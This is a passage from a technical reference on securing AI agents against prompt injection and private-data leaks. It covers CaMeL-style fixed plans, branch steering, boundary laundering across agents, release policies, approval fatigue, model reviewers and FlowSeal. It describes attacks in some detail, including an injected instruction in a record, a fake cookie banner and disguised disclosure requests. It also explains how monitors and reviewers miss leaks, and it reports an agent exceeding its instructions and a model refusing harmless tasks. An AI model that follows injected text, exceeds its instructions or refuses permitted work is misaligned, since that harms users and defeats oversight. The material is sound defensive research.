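AG(call_send_direct_msg ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "in every state on every path". A similar rule for mail would reject the program above, because `address` comes from the quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* would describe the failing path to the planner, which could then switch to the address book. Rules about actual values or lists of readers still have to wait until the program runs. The check also allows for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it may reject some safe programs.

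### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures from the CaMeL paper cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence.

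Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that succeeded in the CaMeL paper's own evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL does not aim to prevent this. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a successful attack.

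An outside test found the same strong security but much lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the published CaMeL code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without an attack. The adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and *SecureClaw* presents a competing defence, which completed 59 of those tasks. However, Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with its policy checks on, so the 77% may be too high for a pipeline with strict policies.

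The fixed program and the policy checks stop different attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 task-attack pairs in AgentDojo's banking environment. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would not normally include, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. Fixing the program in advance should stop these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the program may already contain the steps the attacker needs, so protection depends on checking the values.

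With policy checks off, two of the 97 attacks still succeeded. In both, the task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had written a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the instructions in the file, so the file's author could choose the actions even though the program was fixed in advance.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

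A program can use a value that is not available during planning, such as the name of Priya's file, and it can choose between cases defined in advance. But if Alex says, "Do whatever Priya's last email asks," the email could request a file, a meeting or a payment, and the planner must write the program before the email is read. The planner can write a branch for each likely request and leave the rest unhandled, or write a program as general as the one that failed in the banking test.

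In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attribute most of their CaMeL agents' failed tasks to committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent cannot. In some runs, a tool-using agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program that had requested the data carried on because the planner had not anticipated the substitution. The planner also has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

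Planning ahead seems hardest for agents that operate a screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes a program with branches for the screens it predicts. At each branch point, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run did not use.

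Foerster and colleagues argue that screen tasks depend less on live observation than people assume. Their system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. They also adapted FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step with the full history. On 60 tasks, FIDES had about the same success rate within five attempts as CaMeL-NOVA, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

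In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested a later system, COBRA, on 361 desktop tasks, with the same model in every role and up to five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it had to plan in advance. Kimi K2.5, an open model, fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. Planning in advance is therefore possible for this kind of work, but agents still complete fewer tasks that way.

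### Branch steering

Every branch that depends on untrusted data gives an attacker some influence over the program. Suppose Alex tells the assistant to send Marco the sales figures if the company has published them, and the planner writes a branch that checks a web page. Anyone who can write on that page can try to make the check succeed. If it does, the program sends the figures without departing from its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, meaning that untrusted data selects among branches already in the plan.

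A policy limiting who may read the figures would still protect them, because Marco is not a permitted reader. Such policies are harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because a click at a given position might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a routine step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the vision model's answer against the page's code or against other models did not reliably prevent such attacks.

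Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for branch steering and ran 74 of its attacks against both an ordinary agent and CaMeL-NOVA. The ordinary agent failed in 67 cases and CaMeL-NOVA in 65, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection against attacks that stayed within it. Because CaMeL-NOVA has no policies on values, these results do not show how CaMeL would perform with its policy checks on.

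In COBRA, the planner also sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. A branch may contact only certain sites, and where COBRA has an approved list of a site's operations, it can also restrict the operations and the values they use. Software between the agent and the network checks each request against the current branch's limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's utility on tasks without attacks. The researchers designed the benchmark around COBRA's own components, but the system also did well on attacks from other benchmarks. One of those included 14 attacks that misused a permitted site. All 14 succeeded when COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, but COBRA blocked them all when it had lists of the sites' operations.

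The software enforces the limits whatever the vision model outputs, but a language model writes those limits. When Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 sets of limits by hand, 28 were correct, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an operation it should have refused. COBRA also does not verify whether a branch's condition is true, so the attacker can still choose between two outcomes if Alex has authorised both.

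### Several agents

In many pipelines, an orchestrator agent delegates work to specialised agents, each of which treats the agent that calls it as its user. The orchestrator agent is a language-model agent, unlike the ordinary software this reference calls the orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether such a system has control-flow integrity if every agent runs CaMeL. This property holds if the system can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

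They built a counterexample in which a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack:

1. The orchestrator agent asks a database agent for the applicants' details. One record contains an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.
2. Neither agent's planner sees the record, so both follow their original programs.
3. The orchestrator agent's program puts the summary, with the injected instruction, into a request to a notification agent.
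4. The notification agent's planner reads the whole request as its user's instruction and writes a program that also emails the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that control-flow integrity fails in any system of this kind that has at least two agents and a tool with untrusted output. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to return any tool's output, or to use one tool's output in a request to another tool or agent. Untrusted text can then reach a planner as an instruction in two ways. If the agent with the untrusted tool can call another agent, it can put the tool's output into that agent's instructions. Otherwise, the agent that calls it can receive the output and send it back in a second request.

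Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message that the receiving planner sees and a set of variables that its program can use but whose contents the planner does not see. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their records of sources and readers. Each agent's possible programs therefore depend only on trusted text. Inserting these programs wherever one agent calls another gives a plan for the whole system that also depends only on trusted text, which restores control-flow integrity.

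To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table also gives utility on the 97 tasks without attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of those harmless tasks, so its utility figures cover the other 45.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: separate CaMeL agents | Attack success: multi-CaMeL | Utility: no CaMeL | Utility: separate CaMeL agents | Utility: multi-CaMeL |
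|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those attacks but performed worse than separate CaMeL agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in performance as generally modest. That description fits the two strongest models better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost another 13 and 15 percentage points.

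The experiments used no security policies, so they tested control over which steps run. A wrong address could still enter a permitted step, and untrusted data can still influence which planned branch the system takes. The current code also inherits gaps that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking, so it may not detect that a message depends on a tool's output.

### The argument over fixed plans

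Garby and colleagues think building the two-model split into the architecture is unnecessarily rigid. In their system, a program can copy or clear the model's conversation whenever it needs isolation, and label checks protect the tools. A program can also explicitly endorse a file as trusted, which lets the system pay a bill as the file describes. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both because the attacker had replaced the contents of an endorsed file. Without endorsement, the system blocked that attack but also could not do the legitimate task.

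The opposing view is that an agent should not be able to do everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025), which Willison quotes, recommends constraining agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Foerster and colleagues add that a person can inspect a complete plan before the agent carries it out, and they expect better planners to reduce the loss of utility. In the multi-agent tests, the strongest models lost less utility, which supports that expectation. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI, but he worries that users will have to write policies and approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests.

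A fixed plan suits a narrow, repeated job much better than an open-ended request such as "deal with my mail". A shop's support agent might handle a dozen kinds of request, and a developer can write and test a plan for each. For less predictable work, the planner can ask the user for missing information before it commits to a plan. Zingrillo and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value, such as a delivery address. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when no attack was present, and none of the 11 attacks succeeded. When the user instead told it to use the value on file, no attack succeeded, but COBRA stopped without completing any of the tasks. Asking helps only if the user knows the answer, and Alex may have delegated the task to avoid looking it up.

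## Deciding when private data may be released

An assistant that never discloses private data is safe but often useless. Priya may decide that Marco can have the quarterly total after all, or Alex may need to send one payroll figure to the company's accountant. In both cases the labels exclude the recipient, so the enforcement layer blocks the email until somebody makes an exception. A deliberate, authorised exception of this kind is a release, which computer scientists usually call declassification.

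Deciding whether to release private data requires judgement, which the rest of the design avoids. The labels on a draft reply can show that it may contain Priya's figures, but not whether she would want Marco to have them. The designer can assign that decision to a fixed rule, a person or a second model.

| Decider | What it goes by | What holds if the agent's model is deceived | How it usually fails |
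|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Labels, recipients and recorded approvals | Only releases that the rule describes can happen | The rule is broader than its author intended |
| Person | A description of the proposed action | Nothing leaves without an approval | The person approves without noticing the problem |
| Second model | The proposed action and some reference material | The check runs, but its answer may be wrong | The model misses a disguised disclosure or assumes consent |

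### Fixed release rules

A narrow rule leaves few decisions to the agent's model. The rule for Priya's exception could allow Marco to receive the quarterly total, rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, until Friday. If the figures stay out of the model's context, ordinary software can calculate the rounded total and insert it into the email. A deceived model could then choose when to send the email, but it could not add the regional breakdown.

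Priya's approval has to reach the software through a channel the model cannot write to, such as a form she opens under her own login. An email stating that she agrees is not enough, because Marco could have written it.

A policy can also limit how much a release reveals. The typed labels in FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, let a policy release a yes-or-no answer derived from private data but block free text. The developer still has to limit the number of answers.

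Other rules depend on what led the agent to propose the release. Under robust declassification, untrusted text must not be able to trigger a release. Kolluri and colleagues apply this to tools that send data out, allowing a call if the model chose it in a trusted context or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

This rule stops a stranger's email from causing a release, but it relies on the model whenever the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues argue that releases in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", but they also acknowledge that models misread instructions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues list the planner's model among the components they trust. The rule therefore guarantees that injected instructions cannot cause a release, but confidentiality still depends on the model.

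### Microsoft's sample policy

Microsoft has published a policy of this kind for an agent that posts messages to Teams channels. It is written in Rego, a policy language, and applies the first test that succeeds:

| Order | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The context is trusted | Allow |
| 2 | Every channel member may read the message | Allow |
| 3 | The number of members who may not read it is at least zero | Ask the user |
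| 4 | No earlier test succeeded | Deny |

Suppose a planning document contains both the date of the next meeting and Priya's figures. Its label marks it as trusted and lists only Alex and Priya as readers. Alex asks the assistant to post the date in a channel that includes Marco, and the model posts the figures too by mistake. The context contains only Alex's request and the trusted document, so the first test allows the post without comparing the document's readers with the channel's members.

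If the assistant had read Marco's mail first, the context would have been untrusted. The second test would have failed because Marco may not read the figures, and the third would have sent the post to Alex for approval. So the policy catches a release that an injection might have caused but allows the same release when the model makes it by mistake. The first test doesn't follow Microsoft's advice, in the same article, that designers assume a model's mistake can cause anything the agent is able to do for a user.

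The policy also never reaches its final rule, because a count cannot be negative and so the third test always succeeds. Changing "at least zero" to "more than zero" would make no difference, since the second test already handles zero. As a result, every unauthorised post from an untrusted context triggers a prompt, and none is refused outright. A company that never wants certain data to leave, such as the payroll table, has to add a separate refusal before these tests.

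The second test also depends on an accurate list of channel members. If a failed lookup returned an empty list, nobody on it would lack permission, so the policy would allow the post. The policy should refuse the post when the lookup fails.

A safer version would compare readers first and ask about any release to a new reader, even when the context is trusted. It would ask more questions, and its protection would depend on how carefully people answer them.

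### Approval fatigue

Microsoft warns that human approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that human approval is still the usual safeguard in commercial agents. It also found that the alternative is often a model that reviews actions, and that users have little or no control over this model.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. The company's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because the refusal rate was only about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

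The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic used the results to promote its automated reviewer. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue. Outside the experiment, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may pay more attention to one plan than to dozens of small requests, but they may also have more reasons to reject a plan.

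Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A short command can run a script that contains almost anything, so even an attentive user may not know what they are approving.

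### Leaks that attentive people miss

Reviewers also miss leaks when they have only one message to judge. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to a friend, and compare it with an agent's version. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

The agent's versions leaked more, but 48.0% of participants preferred them or considered both versions good. In the participants' own drafts, 15.7% of the possible disclosures were made and later rated harmful by the participants. This rate rose to 38.4% when the researchers replaced the drafts of participants who preferred the agent's version with that version, and to 55.0% when they also replaced the drafts of those who liked both.

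These results show a weakness in having Alex approve each draft. Many participants judged the messages by their tone or wording, and a well-written reply to Marco could distract Alex from the figures in it. The results do not measure how often agents leak, because Zhang and colleagues selected six scenarios in which the agent's message included every sensitive item.

A better approval screen can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are dangerous because of earlier steps. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't see the violation if the approval prompt shows only the last step.

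They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of them in breach of the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
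| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced them further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study therefore does not establish that the screen stating the consequence is better than the full log. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

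The design principles behind the last screen are still sensible. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient, which it takes from the software's records instead of the agent's description. It also states the combined effect in one sentence, with links to the supporting events. For Alex, that sentence could be "This reply uses Priya's sales figures, which Marco may not read."

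The software can show a reviewer only the consequences it detects. Hossain and colleagues found that their monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations, so even a perfect reviewer would have received no warning about the rest.

### Asking people to decide in advance

Standing rules might avoid fatigue, since the user decides once and the software applies the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

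One group of users approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the others, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the second about 54% and the third only about 40%.

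Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so the rules decided little in advance. People often agreed when the assistant asked, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. The tasks never required reading private data, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 later let the assistant read private messages.

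Yan cautions that people who chose "ask" may differ from the others, so the approval rates do not show why they agreed more often. Nothing real was at stake, and the difference from the model-reviewed group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer should still not treat "ask" as a boundary. If a task never needs a category of data, the developer can set that category to "never" instead of leaving the choice to the user.

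Asking people fewer questions should also help them answer carefully. Kolluri and colleagues found that their policy-aware agent, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. They assumed that people always answer correctly, so they measured interruptions but not mistakes.

### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands that testers mostly approved. Its performance did not decline during a session, but it still let through about one in nine of these commands.

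How well such a reviewer works depends partly on what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. The classifier therefore doesn't directly read instructions injected into tool results, and the agent cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe.

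An early version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated some earlier remark as consent. The same mistake could release Priya's figures if the classifier took her permission to give Marco the total as permission to give him the whole report.

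Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action such as data exfiltration that the classifier is designed never to approve. The classifier no longer has discretion over consent in these categories, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of them.

### FlowSeal's argument against self-policing

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, designed FlowSeal, a reviewer specifically for releases of private data. They point out that a system prompt can tell the agent's own model to verify identities and obtain consent whenever somebody requests such data, but the model first has to recognise the request. It judges this partly from text the requester wrote, so an attacker can disguise the request and prevent the model from starting the procedure at all.

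Shim and colleagues used SPR, a simulation framework that repeatedly improves attacks and defensive prompts against each other. One of its defensive prompts lays out the consent procedure as a strict sequence of states. SPR's own attacks extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items from an agent with this prompt, while three new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The new attacks make disclosure look like ordinary work, or arrange it so that no single message looks like a request for private data. They contain no injected instructions.

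An earlier, simpler SPR prompt leaked less than the more elaborate one under all three new attacks, although it was slightly weaker against the old ones.

### How FlowSeal decides

FlowSeal puts an interceptor, which is ordinary code, between the agent and its tools. It handles a release as follows:

1. Before the task, the owner or the software registers each sensitive record with a label that gives its owner and permitted recipients.
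2. The interceptor treats all these records as potentially present in the agent's output, and derived text inherits its sources' restrictions.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor extracts the content and the recipient. It allows anything to recipients on the owner's trusted list and nothing to those on a blocked list.
4. For other recipients, it sends the proposed text and the records they may not see to a separate model, the checker. The checker sees none of the conversation and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.
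5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

In symbols, the interceptor lets content c go to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

Here ℓ gives the label, and declassify is the checker. The first condition is an ordinary label comparison, while the second is a model's judgement.

Shim and colleagues prove that no sequence of agent actions can send content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The theorem guarantees that the check takes place, but not that its result is correct. The exception is large because, when a record is off limits to a recipient who is on neither list, every message to that recipient depends on the checker.

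The proof also assumes that the interceptor recognises every sensitive record and every outgoing call. In one failed test, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. Its pseudocode lets unclassified tools run unchecked, so if a developer adds a sharing tool and forgets to classify it, that tool can release private data. Refusing unclassified tools would be safer. The pseudocode checks whether a recipient is trusted before it looks at the records, so developers should make sure that consent for one record doesn't exempt that recipient from every later check.

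Isolating the checker removes much, but not all, of the attacker's influence. The attacker can still affect one of the checker's two inputs, the proposed text, because the model that writes it has read the attacker's messages.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model because it might make the agent disclose data "without even invoking the defense modules". That is hard to reconcile with their design, because if the interceptor handles every outgoing call, an injected agent cannot bypass it. An injection aimed at the checker is a more plausible danger, but the experiments did not test one.

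### FlowSeal's results

The main experiment used 105 scenarios from SPR and ran each three times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. Another model judged whether each protected item had leaked. The leak rate is the share of protected items that leaked, averaged over scenarios.

| New attack | Leak rate, prompt-only defence | Leak rate, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure presented as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
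| Disclosure through the agent's choices | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal's leak rate under the first attack also stayed below 2% with two other models running the agent. Its worst result was 3.3%, on scenarios adapted from another benchmark.

FlowSeal's utility was 72.4%, compared with only 44.7% for the prompt in the table. The baseline with the highest utility, SPR's simpler prompt, reached 75.9% but leaked much more than FlowSeal, at 31.8% and 54.7% under the first two attacks.

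These utility tasks did not require private data. A typical one asked for general advice on supporting a relative's mental health, not for the relative's diagnosis. The tasks show that FlowSeal seldom interferes with harmless requests, but not whether it can release private data when appropriate.

A small live test used real Gmail and Notion accounts holding invented data. Under the second attack, the leak rate was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model advises the agent, and 0% with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker could not block a write, and in one run it accepted a justification from the attacker's page. The test counted only facts copied word for word into Notion, so it would not have counted a paraphrase or a fact revealed by what the agent left alone.

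### What the parts of FlowSeal contribute

Shim and colleagues also removed or altered one part at a time and repeated the first attack.

| Version | Leak rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without the detailed privacy prompt | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |

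The interceptor matters a great deal, mostly because it calls the checker. When the checker approved everything, the leak rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower than with no interceptor.

FlowSeal's protection depends partly on how the agent's model behaves. Removing the detailed prompt raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 8.8%, although Shim and colleagues describe the prompt as not security-critical. Their reason is that the interceptor should block a leak even if the agent ignores its instructions. Without the detailed prompt, the agent probably proposed more messages containing private data, and the checker missed some of them. With a fixed rule instead of the checker, a worse prompt would have reduced utility without increasing leaks.

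The last row shows how much the agent depends on the checker to complete tasks. Every recipient in these scenarios was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent, so the agent could not complete any task when the checker always refused. The labels alone were not enough to distinguish a harmless reply from a leak. The remaining 1.3% is surprising, since no text should have reached an unknown recipient. An unclassified tool or an error by the judging model could explain it.

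### Releases that should have gone through

In a separate test, the requests were legitimate and the owners agreed whenever the agent asked, so disclosure was correct. FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the authorised items, while four prompt-based defences disclosed 61.0% to 85.6%.

Shim and colleagues attribute this to caution, because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. But caution explains only part of the gap, because the agent made about a quarter fewer requests yet disclosed only about half as much as the lowest-scoring baseline. Some releases probably failed after the owner had agreed. A company whose assistant regularly has to share records would notice the missing disclosures much sooner than the 3.5-point loss on harmless tasks.

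### FlowSeal and FIDES

In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, ordinary software checks the policy. Shim and colleagues incorrectly state that the agent's model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks.

FIDES has related weaknesses. Its looser release rule relies on the model in a trusted context, and its guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. But a strict comparison of readers would block text derived from a protected record even if the request looked innocent. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their experiments, partly because it did not fit their benchmarks, so their results do not show which system protects data better.

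### Dividing the decisions

For Alex's assistant, fixed rules can settle the clearest cases without a person or a second model. The software allows an email if every recipient already has permission to read everything it could contain, and refuses any release of the payroll table.

The software has to ask someone before it releases Priya's figures, and Alex is the wrong person because Priya gave them to him in confidence. Under Microsoft's sample policy, the software asks the agent's user, which works for data that belongs to the user. FlowSeal asks the record's owner, in this case Priya.

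A second model can check the draft before Priya sees it and reject it if it contains more than Marco asked for. She then has fewer requests to read, and if the model makes a mistake, the mail still cannot go out without her approval. For less sensitive data, such as the time of a team lunch, the developer might let the model approve releases by itself and accept its error rate.

Priya's approval should cover one exact text and one recipient. The orchestrator can store both when she approves and compare them with the call just before it runs. If the assistant has changed a figure or added an address, the orchestrator refuses the call and asks her again.

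## Testing and proving the enforcement layer

Alex's assistant now has rules for releasing Priya's figures, and software that refuses any mail she has not approved. Its developer still has to find out whether that software works. The guarantee covers every possible sequence of model outputs, and a well-behaved model may never produce the ones that break it, so running the assistant with its usual model and counting leaks is not enough. The developer has to do most of the testing without the model.

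### Step 1: list every path

The developer begins by listing every path through which a model output can affect anything outside the pipeline, including each tool, any code the agent can run, tools on the provider's servers, the program that displays answers, stored notes and log files. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a design for combining several agent safeguards, recommends grouping these paths by effect instead of by tool name. Email, a web request, a browser, a command line and a remote agent can all send the same data out, so a rule attached only to the mail tool leaves the other four open.

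A list based on design documents will miss whatever the designers forgot, as happened with web page previews in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The developer can check the list by running the pipeline on a network that records all traffic, including name lookups, and looking for connections missing from the list. This finds only the paths that the test runs use, so the network should also block everything not on the list.

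### Step 2: replace the model with a script

The developer then replaces the model with a short program that proposes forbidden actions. The rest of the pipeline still works because it receives the same kind of structured request, and the tester doesn't need to know how to deceive a model. For Alex's assistant, the script could load Priya's figures into the context and try the following actions.

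| Proposed action | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Mail the figures to Marco | Refused |
| Mail them to a group that includes Marco | Refused |
| Save them to a new file, then mail the file to Marco | The file keeps the label, so the mail tool refuses |
| Overwrite the policy file | Refused |
| Run a program that opens its own connection | No connection |
| Put a figure in the address of an image in the answer | The image does not load |
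| Change one digit after Priya approves a text for Marco | Refused |
| Send Marco the exact text that Priya approved | Delivered |

The last row matters because a broken mail tool would pass all the other mail tests. The tester should also check the destination, for example a mailbox that stands in for Marco's, instead of relying on the orchestrator's report of a refusal. Zheng and Yang distinguish between an action the model proposes, one the software approves and one that takes place, and their main measure counts only harmful actions that take place.

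Their own test suite applies this method on a large scale. It assumes a fully compromised model and introduces 32 kinds of fault, such as an expired permit or a missing source label, in four areas of work, with 20 variants of each combination. With every safeguard on, none of the 2,560 attacks caused a harmful effect. The strongest incomplete configuration they compared allowed 65.6% of them. That share matches 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and area, so the variants within each combination probably all had the same result, which would make the suite closer to 128 tests than to 2,560.

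Zheng and Yang run a security start-up and wrote both the suite and the system it tests, so the perfect score is not surprising. They also caution that the score does not estimate the chance of a real attack succeeding. Their more useful results come from switching off individual safeguards, which let through between 4 and 24 of the 128 combinations each time. Any developer can switch off checks in the same way, and if every test still passes without a check, the tests do not cover it.

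### Step 3: test refusals, retries and logs

A refusal can leak information. If the assistant tries to open a file and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the context now shows that the file exists, and the model can tell Marco. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that ordinary label tracking can't track this leak because the refused call returned no data. One refusal reveals little, but a series of them can show which records exist and which are protected.

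Chinaei's system records each refusal and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, it blocked all three attack scenarios, while ordinary tracking blocked none. A simpler precaution is to return the same message whether a file is missing or forbidden. The developer can also give the refusal the same label as the file, just as an empty result from a search of confidential mail would carry the mail's label.

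To find leaks of this kind, the tester runs the pipeline twice, changing only the secret between runs, and compares everything that reaches an outsider. This includes the number and order of messages, error texts, the number of retries, and any log that people outside the reader set can open. As in the definition of noninterference, the script has to react to the context. For example, it could propose one permitted call if revenue is above four million and a different one otherwise.

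Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that some leaks appear only in such a comparison. In their example, an assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in two runs, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Thursday in the second because of that difference, it has leaked something about the interview, although either offer would be fine alone. The rule it breaks is that, for all runs t and t′,

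if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

In this rule, low(t) is the task and other harmless inputs, hi(t) is the private context, and D selects what the purpose allows the assistant to use, in this case which slots are free. obs(t) is what the assistant discloses, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy. The rule compares runs, and a run compared with itself always satisfies it, so no single run can break the rule. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any of these leaks, whatever model or method it uses.

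Nine language models almost always approved such a case when they reviewed it one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs. A single-run monitor cannot prevent these leaks without false alarms. The guarantee for Alex's assistant, for example, blocks harmless mail to Marco.

With a real model, two outputs may differ by chance, so the tester has to compare many runs. A script that always responds to the same context in the same way avoids this problem.

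### Step 4: measure utility with enforcement on

Finally, the developer puts the real model back and measures how many legitimate tasks it completes with every check switched on. A benchmark average is a poor guide to any one pipeline. When Costa and colleagues turned on the checks for a basic agent running on GPT-4o, its completion rate went from 70% to 73% on travel tasks but fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

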